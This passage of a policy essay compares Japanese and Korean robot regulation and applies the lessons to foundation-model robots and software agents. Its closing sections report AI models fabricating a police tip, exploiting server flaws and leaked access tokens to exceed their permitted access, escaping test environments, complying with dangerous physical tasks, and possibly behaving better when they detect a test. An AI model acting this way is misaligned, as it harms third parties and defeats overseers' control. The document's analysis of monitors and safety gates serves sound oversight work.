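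| Korea's factory humanoids | Relaxed the fence rule | Applicant, to the sandbox committee | Not public | Latest trial approved in October 2026 | No general rule yet |

### Trial, conditions, general rule

Korea's delivery robots came closest to the path both governments intended. Firms first ran a few robots under exemptions with many conditions. The legislature then wrote a general rule that kept the safety test and the insurance and dropped most of the other conditions. Japan's delivery robots took a similar path more slowly. In both countries, the general rule dropped the requirement for an attendant beside the robot.

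Riding robots did not get past the trial stage, because the 2015 national rule allowed only more trials. Walking robots are further behind. In a July 2026 paper, the Cabinet Office promises to set clear criteria by the end of the year for testing them on public roads, and names Sendai and Kitakyushu as the cities concerned.

With care robots the order was reversed, and most of the evidence on whether they helped came after nursing homes had bought them. This happened because ISO wrote its standard while most of the machines were prototypes, and the homes needed no exemption to buy them. If Korea buys the first 250 humanoids on schedule, it may also be buying before most of the evidence is available.

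Korea may have moved faster than Japan on pavement robots partly because its exemptions are held by particular firms, which stand to lose their business if an exemption runs out before the law changes. Japan grants permission through zones, which can stay as they are for years without putting anyone out of business.

### What 2,400 clean deliveries prove

The Korean delivery robot Gaemi made more than 2,400 deliveries between May and early July 2024 without an accident, according to Song. A police official told the reporter that robots seemed to meet a minimum level of safety, because there had been no accidents since the first pavement trials in 2019.

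If every delivery has the same chance *p* of an accident, and no delivery affects the next, the chance of completing 2,400 deliveries without an accident is (1 − *p*)²⁴⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.00125, or 1 in 800. The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 1 in 800 per delivery.

The rule of thumb used earlier for Tsukuba's Segways gives the same answer, because 3 divided by 2,400 is 1 in 800. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A robot with that accident rate would cause an average of three accidents in 2,400 deliveries, but about one time in twenty it would complete them all without an accident.

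The Gaemi would need 300,000 deliveries without an accident, or 297,600 more, to show that its accident rate is below 1 in 100,000. At that summer's pace of about 1,200 a month, this would take about 20 years. A single accident would raise the required total to about 474,000, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74.

Ten services of the same size could together reach 300,000 in about two years if they all reported to one office. That is a good reason to collect accident reports nationally, but their figures can be combined only if the robots and their surroundings are similar enough.

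Even one robot's deliveries are neither independent nor alike. On the trip that Song followed, the Gaemi stopped at the entrance to a car park because its maker had surveyed the area and marked the entrance in advance. Two thousand trips along surveyed streets provide little evidence about unsurveyed ones, and trips between May and July provide no evidence about ice. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula's estimate, and the formula cannot be used to calculate how much larger.

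### Easy routes and willing applicants

Trial permits deliberately limit robots to easier conditions. For example, they kept Tsukuba's Segways to wide paths and Mobin's robot indoors in heavy rain. A clean trial record is therefore evidence of how the robot performs under those conditions, and the general rule often removes some of them.

Accompanying staff distort the record most. Suppose an attendant prevents nine out of ten accidents. If the record shows that robots with an attendant have at most 1 accident in 800 deliveries, it shows only that robots without one would have at most 1 in 80. Correcting the record would require the real proportion, which nobody knows.

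The projects approved in the Korean sandbox also probably lean towards those that few people opposed. Asia Economy's *They Said They Would Really Let Us Do Business* reported in 2020 that firms in industries with sharp conflicts did not dare to apply. The success of the approved projects is therefore weaker evidence about contested ones.

Officials then have to evaluate the trial results, often without having agreed on criteria beforehand. Asan Nanum Foundation (2022), a Korean organisation that supports start-ups, found no provision in the sandbox laws on how a firm should prove safety. Ministries often judged the evidence only after the trial ended. One participant completed a trial without an accident, applied to extend it in order to expand the service, and received additional conditions instead.

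Another firm in the foundation's report spent three years building and testing a small ship powered by fuel cells, but the ministry said the data were insufficient for a new rule. The firm applied for a further trial with a larger ship, then withdrew the application after a year's delay. Officials had worried that a second exemption would look like favouritism.

The ministry may well have been right about the data, since a short clean record proves little for either a ship or a delivery robot. Its refusal to allow a way of collecting more data is harder to defend. The foundation proposes a reasonable compromise in which the government would use the first two years of a trial to decide what counts as proof, and the firm would have the remaining two years to provide it. This would also have prevented some of Tsukuba's arguments with the police.

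The Korean government has accepted much of this criticism. In 2024 it promised a standard method for verifying safety and for choosing which data to collect. Operating guidelines followed in 2025, which the patent attorney 권은구 (2026) attributes in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* to repeated problems with excessive conditions, unclear measures and late changes to the law.

### Officials who promote what they regulate

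Both countries set up their schemes to help industry. Japan approved its robot zones because strict laws were holding the industry back, according to *Regulation of Unknown* (Weng, 2016). *규제혁신의 정치경제* reports that Korea's President Moon Jae-in had strongly opposed a similar bill under the previous government but promoted the sandbox once in office. The study attributes this partly to a weak economy and enthusiasm for a "fourth industrial revolution".

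Governments measure success in money and jobs. When the Korean sandbox passed 1,000 approvals in 2023, the announcement credited the approved firms with about 18 trillion won of investment, 600 billion won of extra sales and 14,000 new jobs, according to Asia Economy's *Regulatory Sandbox Approvals Surpass 1,000 Cases... Attracting 18 Trillion Won in Investment*. These figures don't separate what the exemptions caused from what the firms would have done anyway, and they don't measure safety.

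Officials whose main job is safety also face this pressure. Asia Economy's *Operation of Private Mediation Body to Resolve Regulatory Sandbox 'Delays in Review'* describes a 2024 plan to give sandbox results more weight in ministries' performance evaluations and to reward the ministries that did best.

One argument for such pressure is that officials can expect blame if they approve a robot that injures someone, but hardly anyone notices when they reject a useful one. Without it, a safety ministry may reject too many applications or add conditions until the business fails. At the time of the 2024 plan, 78 applications had been waiting for more than a year.

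But this argument only supports having promoters present when officials decide whether to allow a trial, not letting them judge the results. In Tsukuba's recent hearings, the city argued for its vehicles and the police asked for the number of emergency stops, which is close to a sound division of labour. Korea's arrangement for delivery robots is weaker because KIRIA is both promoter and certifier. A good first step would be to give the accident reports and test results to a body with no duty to promote robots.

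### How many exemptions became rules

The Korean government has published counts of sandbox approvals and of the rule changes that followed. The counts cover every industry in the scheme, including finance and health, and no separate total exists for robots.

| Date | Approvals | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 227 | 9 |
| Early 2022 | more than 600 | 129 |
| Mid-2024 | 1,266 | 308 |
| January 2025 | 1,737 | 372 |
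| August 2025 | 2,136 | 1,374 |

The first two rows come from Asia Economy's *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation* and Smart City Korea's *What has changed in our daily life in the regulatory sandbox*. The third comes from the 2024 plan, and the last two come from Kim and Cho (2025), in *Socio-Technical Transitions*.

Between 2022 and January 2025, there was roughly one rule change for every four or five approvals. Seven months later the ratio was nearly two thirds, probably because the earlier figures count changes to rules while the last counts projects whose rules have changed, and one new rule can cover several projects. Ministries are unlikely to have rewritten a thousand rules in that time. For a firm with an exemption, the count of projects is more useful.

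Nobody seems to publish the number of exemptions that expired without a change in the law. If the August 2025 figures are right, at most 762 had expired this way by then, but many of those projects were probably still running. In 2020 more than nine in ten participants told the government they were satisfied with the scheme, but some were already worried about what would happen if their exemption ended before the law changed. The government answered only that a bill was before the National Assembly, according to Moon, in *Government*.

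Amendments that took effect in 2022 let firms move from a finished trial to a temporary permit while they wait for the law to change. This helps the firms but makes failures harder to count, because an exemption that never leads to a change in the law can continue as a temporary permit.

Kim and Cho also studied why some rules changed faster than others. They compared the time to a rule change with the number of patents the firms filed, how often people searched for the technology online and how many news articles mentioned it. Rules changed faster when there was more news coverage and slower when people searched more, while patents had no significant direct effect. None of these variables measures how the trial went. The study also groups rules that took more than three years to change with rules that never changed, so it cannot distinguish a slow success from a failure.

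Japan's sandbox, which dates from 2018, is much smaller. By March 2025 it had certified 33 plans involving 152 entities, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Japan's Regulatory Sandbox*. The economy ministry (METI) had certified 21 plans by March 2026, none of them in the final year, according to its *規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果（令和8年1月～3月）* (2026). Firms have made far more use of a service for checking whether existing rules apply to their plans, and it had produced 302 answers.

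The two sandboxes also differ in what they allow. *Japan's Regulatory Sandbox* (Okada, 2023) describes the Japanese tests as taking place under limited conditions that conform to existing regulations, whereas a Korean exemption can set a rule aside. Japan publishes its test results, which matters more for safety than the number of approvals. These figures do not include an official count of the resulting rule changes.

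### Do sandboxes hold up the law?

The usual argument for a sandbox is that it breaks a deadlock. The law firm One Asia Lawyers explains, in an account of the Japanese scheme, that regulators are reluctant to reform a rule without enough evidence, but the rule itself prevents firms from gathering that evidence.

Critics reply that once firms have their exemptions, the government can put off revising the rule. *Care Robots* (Yun, 2026) reports that Korean law does not require ministries to finish revising a rule before the exemption ends. Home-sharing, a business model more than ten years old, still depends on exemptions. Critics call the result a "regulatory reprieve". In April 2025, Korea introduced a faster procedure for projects that closely resemble ones already approved, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. This saves applicants time, but when several firms ask for the same exemption,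 changing the rule would make more sense.

Firms may be losing patience. Applications to the sandbox's information technology branch fell from 110 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, and there had been only 33 in 2026 by July. A start-up with an AI care robot had spent four months in preliminary talks, partly over whether the robot was a medical device or a welfare device. Lee Won-woo, a law professor at Seoul National University, told Yun that the real problem is a legal system that forbids whatever it doesn't explicitly permit. On this view, the sandbox helps a bad system survive by making it bearable.

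Sandboxes also face a democratic objection. 권은구 points out that the patients, pedestrians and telephone callers in recent trials never applied to a sandbox. A legislature has to debate a new rule in public, but an exemption can expose the same people to the same risk after a committee negotiates the terms with the applicant. Liability for damage remains, but it helps only after someone has been hurt.

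The Korean delivery-robot case is good evidence against the claim of delay, because the government brought the law forward by two years. Privacy law is a second example. Some robot firms had needed exemptions to train their software on original street footage, but in August 2026 the National Assembly passed a general rule that allows such use of personal data if anonymised data are inadequate, the purpose serves the public and the privacy commission approves. The rule takes effect six months after promulgation.

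Quick lawmaking also has dangers. After trials, Korea dropped the licence requirement for electric scooters in December 2020, then restored it with other restrictions in May 2021. The Asan Nanum Foundation reports that accidents rose from 897 in 2020 to 1,735 in 2021, though more riding could explain part of the increase. Several foreign operators left Korea.

So the sandbox can speed up a law or take its place, depending largely on whether anyone has to act when the trial ends. In August 2026 the Korean government promised to make revising the rules mandatory. Requiring a decision by a fixed date, with published reasons, would be safer than requiring a looser rule, because some trials should end in a refusal.

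### Weng's four parts

Weng would not leave the work to zones and new rules alone. Weng (2017), in *Towards Integrated Governance for Intelligent Robots*, argues from a study of the Japanese zones that revising existing laws is not enough, and proposes four measures that depend on one another:

- *Special zones* uncover unexpected risks before a robot goes on sale, and soften the shock of its arrival.
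- *Certification* deals with physical safety and should eventually cover ethical hazards too, such as deception or addiction to a robot.
- *Professional ethics* guides engineers, because regulators are unlikely to know as much about the machines as the people who build them.
- *Social design* covers a robot's manners, such as how close it comes to people, and the laws and institutions around it.

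The six cases support combining tools, since street trials and laboratory tests covered different questions and neither covered manners, such as who enters a crowded lift first.

Professional ethics is the hardest part to assess. Korea never issued its robot ethics charter, but robots still reached the pavements. None of the six cases clearly shows an ethics code stopping a bad design, though that doesn't make ethics useless.

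Weng also wants robots to have a special legal status between objects and persons. His example is a drunk man who kicked a Pepper robot in a shop in Yokosuka. Japanese law could treat this as property damage or obstruction of business, but not as an injury. The later cases give little reason to create such a status, since Korea only had to count certified robots as pedestrians in traffic law.

A larger weakness of the scheme is its emphasis on the design stage. Many of the surprises came later, when staff left lifting robots in the corridor or a patrol robot failed to detect a folding table. Operators' duties and shared accident reports should be added to Weng's four measures. They are still the least developed part of the system in both countries.

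## Which lessons hold for robots run by foundation models

Most robots in the six cases did one job, such as carrying parcels along a route the maker had surveyed or lifting people. A robot run by a foundation model may attempt whatever its owner asks for, and the maker can replace the model overnight. A laboratory can test such a robot's brakes, battery and stop button much as before, but its behavior is harder to certify because certification depends on three assumptions.

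### What certification assumes

The maker has to be able to declare an intended use. In ISO's example of a robot that fetches things for older people, the makers ruled out knives. A maker can enforce that on a robot with a fixed menu of tasks by leaving knives off the menu. But if the robot takes spoken instructions, someone can ask for "the thing next to the bread", and the exclusion works only if the model recognises that the thing is a knife.

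The maker also has to be able to list the hazards. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has a much longer table of properties to verify than the previous edition, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). Such a table works for hazards that come from the machine itself, such as crushing or electric shock. But a robot that follows open-ended instructions can also create hazards by combining ordinary objects, such as a spray can and a hot hob. A home with 200 movable objects has 19,900 possible pairs, and the danger can also depend on the state of the objects, such as whether the hob is on.

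Finally, the robot has to keep behaving as it did in the test. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, argues that a robot that learns on site may differ substantially 90 days after its assessment, and calls this the "static certification problem". A software update can also change every robot of the same model overnight, whereas mechanical wear is gradual and affects one robot at a time.

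### A new model overnight

Suppose a certified home robot has a wheeled base and one arm. The base travels at up to 3 km/h, and the arm pushes with at most 60 newtons, about the weight of a six-kilogram bag. At two in the morning the maker installs a new model that understands more instructions and can handle more kinds of object. The robot and its figures are invented, but the maker of any such robot would have to go through a list like this one:

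| What the laboratory tested | After the update |
|---|---|
| The stop button halts the robot | Still holds, if the stop circuit works without the model |
| The base stays below 3 km/h | Still holds, if a separate controller enforces the limit |
| The arm pushes with at most 60 newtons | Still holds for the empty gripper |
| The robot does not tip over | Still holds up to the tested load and reach |
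| The robot stops for a person in its way | Holds if a separate safety scanner detects the person; needs a new test if the model does |
| The robot leaves knives and medicines alone | Needs a new test |
| The robot declines dangerous instructions | Needs a new test |

Even the results that still hold may no longer be enough to show that the robot is safe. A force of 60 newtons is a firm push when the gripper's soft pad spreads it over ten square centimetres. If the robot, running the new model, picks up a knife whose tip touches one square millimetre of skin, the same force produces a thousand times the pressure.

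The stop function has a similar problem. Suppose a robot mostly worked in an empty kitchen under its old model, but under the new one it also helps people into their coats. People are now often close to its arm instead of seldom. For a serious but avoidable injury, the risk graph used with ISO 13482 then requires performance level d instead of c. The stop circuit still works as it did in the laboratory, but it may not be reliable enough for the robot's new tasks.

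Retesting a robot's behaviour after an update takes many trials. By the rule of thumb used for Tsukuba's Segways, showing that the robot mishandles a situation less than once in 1,000 times takes 3,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes per trial, testing a single type of situation takes 100 hours, and the next update may arrive within weeks.

### What models did when they controlled robots

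Several experiments from 2026 suggest that makers can't assume their robots will behave well. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models five dangerous tasks. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The other four sounded ordinary, such as a request to put a can on a burner when the can held compressed air.

When a user asked for written instructions, the models refused 73% of the time. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot by setting the positions of its grippers, they refused 19% of the time. Six of the models then controlled a real robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. Three of them also controlled it by setting the angles of its joints and refused in 41% of 252 trials.

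The models often did not act on a hazard they could describe. In text, they gave pressure and explosion as reasons not to heat the can. On the real robot, they went along with the burner task in 174 runs and mentioned neither pressure nor explosion in any of them. In the simulation, telling the models what the objects were did not help.

The study counted refusals, so a clumsy attempt that harmed nothing counts the same as a successful one. It also used only one wording for each task. Sun and colleagues add that models may refuse more often when they detect a test, which would make refusals even rarer in ordinary use. The same problem would affect tests in a certification laboratory.

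*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general-purpose models in 91 simulated household scenes where carrying out the instruction would injure someone or damage something, such as closing a microwave door with a cat in the way. Given the plain instructions, the models refused 28.9% of the time, failed at the task 33.6% of the time and caused harm 37.5% of the time. But when the researchers asked whether instructions in these scenes were risky, ten of the twelve models classified them as risky in more than 87% of cases.

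The simulator does not model heat or poison, so "harm" means only that the dangerous arrangement occurred. Every scene was designed to be dangerous, while most requests in real homes are harmless, so the 37.5% figure is not an accident rate for real homes.

The third experiment had more mixed results. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks, first by asking about them in a chat and then by having the models control a simulated arm. Unsafe actions rose from 14% in the chat to 47% with the arm. The whole increase came from three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase, and the two from OpenAI stayed at or below 10% throughout.

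One of those two, GPT-6 Astra, caused harm in 39% of the episodes when Chang and colleagues reworded the instructions. The tasks and controls differed. Alt's robot had ready-made skills such as picking and pouring, and in the laboratory tasks the model could look up what each container held. A regulator therefore can't apply a model's score on one robot to another. The test has to cover the combination of model, robot and controls that the customer will use.

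These three experiments mostly used general-purpose models. Vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, have a different weakness. The eight that Chang and colleagues tested almost never declined a task, and they caused little harm mainly because they could rarely carry out the instructions.

It is unclear whether robots run by foundation models become safer as they improve. In one set of household tasks in *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe runs stayed at around half. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that 12.5% of successful runs were unsafe for the strongest of four models, compared with 37.5% for the weakest. Both results could be right, since a robot becomes less likely to knock things over as it improves, but also better at carrying out a bad instruction.

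### Limits that the model cannot override

The most familiar remedy is a safety layer, a separate controller that caps force and speed whatever the model commands. Engineers know how to build one, and laboratories can test it. Certifiers should probably require it, because it would also keep the first few rows of the table valid through any number of updates.

But a cap would have prevented few of the accidents in these experiments. It might have made the microwave door hit the cat less hard. It could not have stopped a model from pouring bleach into ammonia, one of the tasks Sun and colleagues used, or from putting a *Salmonella* culture in the wrong fridge, one of Alt's. The models that Chang and colleagues tested did worst on poisoning, where they caused harm 61% of the time, typically by placing a medicine bottle within a baby's reach, which a robot can do slowly and with hardly any force.

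Another kind of safeguard checks the instruction before the robot moves. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) compared several versions. Those based on fixed constraints let through 26 to 39% of unsafe commands. Those that relied on a language model let none through but held back so many safe commands that the robot would have been impractical. The study's own system also let no unsafe commands through and held back fewer safe ones.

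This fits the finding that models recognise danger better when asked about it than when carrying out a task. A maker could use one model to check for danger and another to move the arm. The certifier would need to test how often the gate stops harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones, because an owner whose robot often refuses to fetch a cup will try to switch the gate off.

### Minor and major changes

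이 reports that Kim Jun of KIRIA wants to separate minor changes from major ones, partly so that customers can get the improvements in updates. If Japan's delivery robot association applied its rule on changed control systems to every software update, a firm that updated its robots weekly would need a weekly review.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether its effects are minor. Chang and colleagues cut harm from 37% to 30% by adding a reminder to the models' standing instructions that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings. Deleting that reminder in a later update would presumably raise harm again.

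The purpose of a change is also a poor guide to its effect on safety. The same researchers trained a model called π0.5 further on demonstrations that contained no hazards. It became better at harmless tasks, which a maker would call an improvement, but the share of dangerous scenes in which it caused harm rose from 19% to 35%.

Classifying a change by what it can affect would make more sense. A new voice would be a minor change. Retraining the model that chooses the robot's movements would be a major one unless the maker shows that the new version does no worse than the old one on a fixed set of dangerous scenes. The certifier should keep some of those scenes secret so that makers can't train their models on them.

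Simulation could make such tests affordable. In the gripper trials, Sun and colleagues found almost the same refusal rate in simulation as on the real robot. The rates differed more when the models set joint angles, at 31% against 41%, so a laboratory would still need to repeat some trials on real hardware.

Korea could draw the rest of the procedure from existing recommendations and rules. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that makers verify where an update comes from, check that it suits the hardware, retest the affected safety functions, release it in stages and keep a way to restore the old version. It suggests the United Nations rules on car software updates as a precedent. Perlo, Robey and colleagues note in *Embodied AI* (2025) that China has announced rules on remote updates for self-driving cars, partly because an update can conceal a defect.

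### Monitoring after sale

A maker with many robots in use can gather evidence much faster than a laboratory. Suppose 10,000 home robots each carry out 20 tasks a day, and the maker first gives an update to 100 of them. Those 100 complete 2,000 tasks a day, so 15 days without an accident would rule out an accident rate above 1 in 10,000. The whole fleet would reach the same total in under four hours, but the maker would be testing the update in every household.

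This works only if somebody notices the failures. People will notice a broken vase, but they may not record a medicine bottle within a child's reach until the child opens it. The maker would have to look for dangerous arrangements as well as injuries, which in a home means examining pictures of people's kitchens and bedrooms. The care-home robot in *ARC* uses heat and depth sensors instead of ordinary video, which protects residents' privacy but would make it hard to tell a medicine bottle from a salt shaker.

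*ARC* goes further and makes permission to operate depend on current performance, so the permission lapses when the evidence no longer supports it. This is attractive in a nursing home with staff and records. But a family that depends on its robot might reasonably object if the robot lost its permission because of accidents in other people's homes. Restoring the previous version of the model would usually be a better first response than withdrawing permission.

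Perlo and colleagues want robots to have a "black box" that records what the robot sensed and, if possible, its reasoning in the minutes before an accident. They acknowledge that intruders could steal these recordings. The recordings would help an investigator find out whether the model failed to detect the hazard or detected it and continued, two faults that need different repairs.

### What the law now requires

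Korea's AI Basic Act, as 이현승 quotes it, defines high-impact AI as systems that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The category does not yet include home robots, although one that handles knives seems to fit the definition. The compulsory robot certificate is only for outdoor robots, so neither the high-impact category nor the certificate would require a home robot's maker to have its new model checked. Korea is developing some of the tools it would need to change this. In March 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that a team linked to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute had built a test of whether AI robots follow safety rules while working in factories and homes.

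Japan relies even more on voluntary action. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, sets up a government AI strategy that businesses are expected to cooperate with. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the act contains no fines. Under the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary, developers, providers and business users should assess risks and keep people informed. A home robot maker that ignored the guidelines would still be subject to ordinary product safety and liability law, and some customers might want an ISO 13482 certificate.

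The EU has the most detailed rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, binds makers in every member state and applies from 20 January 2027, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions. Three of its provisions matter for the overnight update:

- *Outside assessment.* The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, lists six categories that need a compulsory check by a third party. One is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".
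- *Substantial modification.* This term covers physical or digital changes that affect safety, but only if the maker did not foresee or plan them and they call for new guards, protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable and strong.
- *Household appliances.* The regulation leaves out appliances for domestic use that already come under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment.

These provisions fit the home robot badly. Using a separate controller to limit force and speed is good engineering, but it arguably means the model is not a safety component, so the maker could avoid an outside check of the part most likely to cause trouble. A planned update does not count as a substantial modification, however much it changes the robot's behaviour. The whole robot may fall outside the regulation if it counts as a household appliance, although the same machine in a nursing home would probably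 be covered.

The paper by Perlo and colleagues quotes a further requirement, that a machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A maker can define the movement space by drawing a map. If the robot does whatever people ask, though, the maker would have to either define its task so broadly that the definition hardly limits anything, or list the permitted tasks and give up much of the robot's appeal.

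In July 2026 the EU also amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, so that most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Previously, the Act covered AI in machinery directly, so one robot could fall under two sets of safety requirements. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including on quality management and monitoring after sale, to apply by 2 August 2028.

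*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains the practical benefit as sparing makers a separate assessment that they should not need under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly does safety-critical work once done by mechanical safeguards or people, and that workers could die if it fails.

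Under the amendment, the Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without the additional AI requirements. These will start on the same day in August 2028 as the AI Act's own requirements for AI in products, under the Act's new timetable. After that, workers' protection will depend on how well the Commission writes the additional requirements.

### A separate law for embodied AI?

Perlo and colleagues argue that existing laws leave too much uncovered. They would require every embodied AI system to pass safety evaluations and get a certificate before public use. The maker would publish a "model card" describing the system's training, its safety test results and where it may operate. Governments could then restrict the system to those settings by law. The tests would be stricter for a self-driving limousine than for a toy.

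One of their better arguments is that product testers, who are used to checking materials and locks, can't realistically be expected to evaluate a robot that reasons about its surroundings. A national laboratory, perhaps within an AI safety institute, could hire people who can. Liability law also needs work, since it is unclear whether the original manufacturer remains responsible when a new model runs on old hardware.

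Some of their other complaints are weaker. They call the EU's record-keeping rules contradictory because the Machinery Regulation requires safety data to be kept for a year and the AI Act for at least six months, but a maker that keeps its records for a year satisfies both. They also wrote before the 2026 amendments, which reduced the overlap between the two laws.

One argument for extending product law is that much of a robot's danger is still mechanical. Machinery inspectors already understand crushed fingers and failed brakes, while a new authority would have to learn about them. Under the European Union regulation, the Commission can also add a category of machine to the list that needs outside assessment without a new law, but it must first consider known accidents and serious "close calls". Uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks can be a reason for the strictest treatment,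 but only if the machine is seriously dangerous to begin with.

Korea's delivery robots are a good precedent for this approach. Lawmakers amended existing laws, and they could require a certificate based on specific tests because the robots did one job in one kind of place. A general law on embodied AI would have to cover surgery, toys and shipyards, and would soon need separate rules for each. Perlo and colleagues accept this and warn governments not to reinvent existing rules.

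The choice between a new legal regime and amended product laws depends partly on how far a model's test results on one robot apply to others. If they applied to all robots, a central authority could approve the model once. GPT-6 Astra got very different results in two simulators, which suggests that they do not. But every ministry would need the same testing expertise and the same collection of dangerous scenes. A shared laboratory working under amended product laws would therefore solve most of the safety problem at less cost than a new legal regime. Japan and Korea already have robot test centres that could do this work.

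## Which lessons hold for software agents

A software agent is roughly a home robot's model without the arm and wheels, acting instead through a browser, a database or a payment account. The model is also the part of the robot that laboratories find hardest to test. Most of the tools from Japan and Korea have rough counterparts for agents, and companies and governments have begun to try some of these. No government seems to have modelled its rules for agents on its robot rules, so the parallels are inferences from the six cases.

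### The Philadelphia tip

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described the murder and had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

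Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the list did not rule out forms. Robot makers can leave similar gaps when they list hazards, and the gaps matter more when a machine chooses its own tasks.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

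The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic published on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the others needed more skill:

- One model could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the server that returned any file on request, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server.
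- Another model read the settings file of a local government's property map, found working access tokens in it and queried the server behind the map directly.
- A model helping a researcher with a statistics project found a token in a state agency's online dashboard. With it, the model got data for which the agency normally charges.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and knew of no case involving customer data. It thinks the model that wrote the tip was only producing example content and did not mean to mislead anyone. That is plausible, but a detective who read the tip could not have known it was example content.

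Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. It is also changing its training but accepts that training alone is not enough for now.

### Road trials and live websites

Testing an agent on random web pages is like sending a robot down random streets without telling the local police. A robot developer in Japan could not run such a trial, because the police would first want to watch the robot on a known route.

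The two are more alike in what happens after an accident. The Japanese criteria require the developer to suspend the trial and any other trials where the robot might have the same fault. Anthropic went further and cut off every internal evaluation, but it made that decision itself, and for more than two months nothing prompted it to do so.

Software agents also start from a different legal position. Traffic law kept robots off the pavement until someone granted an exemption, so developers had to apply. But anyone may open a public web page or fill in a form, and laws against breaking into computers mostly take effect after the break-in, so an AI company has little reason to ask permission before a test. Developers of Korea's restaurant robots had little reason to ask either.

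Live tests can still be useful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's general-release models were switched off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But if a model misbehaves in about one run in five, 43 runs are almost certain to reveal it. Tsukuba's 30,000 kilometres were much less informative because accidents were much rarer.

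However, the people affected had not agreed to take part, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. Offline tests avoid this problem only if they are actually offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. A closed course in Tsukuba does not carry this risk, because a wrong setting cannot turn it into a public road.

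### Limits on where an agent may go

For an agent, the counterpart of a special zone is a list of sites, tools and data that it may use. Singapore recommends this in its January 2026 governance framework for agents, which it describes as the world's first comprehensive one. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the digital ministry's announcement, advises organisations to choose suitable tasks, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and control access to approved services.

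A list of sites would be too coarse on its own. Reading the Philadelphia page was harmless, but submitting the form caused trouble. An agent allowed to read pages but not send anything could not have submitted the tip. The same restriction might not have protected the university, because the model there began by requesting files that the server would return.

The limits also have to be enforced outside the model, just as a separate controller caps a robot's speed. Otherwise an agent that finds an access token in a settings file can extend its own zone. Even enforced limits need checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's models had used various misconfigurations in its sealed-off test environments, though none of these led to a break-in outside.

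Tight limits make agents less useful, as the 6 km/h limit does with delivery robots. An agent that can visit only ten sites is fine for processing a firm's invoices but poor at finding a cheap flight.

### Someone who can stop it

Japanese law requires that a human be able to take over a delivery robot. Under Singapore's framework, organisations should define significant checkpoints where a human must approve the agent's next step. The framework also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. A supervisor who has approved 200 harmless payments may not read the next one closely.

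Anthropic has tried an automatic supervisor, a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is closer to Tsukuba's digital attendant, which slows the vehicle by itself, than to a remote operator watching four robots.

Software agents produce so many records that there is little alternative to using AI to review them. After the earlier break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models did, which would take one person about 4,000 working years to read at one a minute. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Using Claude to check Claude is practical, but the reviewer may miss the same things as the model it reviews, so an outside body should at least recheck a sample.

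Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic tested its newer tools, they blocked all the cases in the October report. This test is necessary but weak, since the company already knew about those cases. The tools may still miss new ones, just as a patrol robot that can now detect folding tables may still fail to detect a deckchair.

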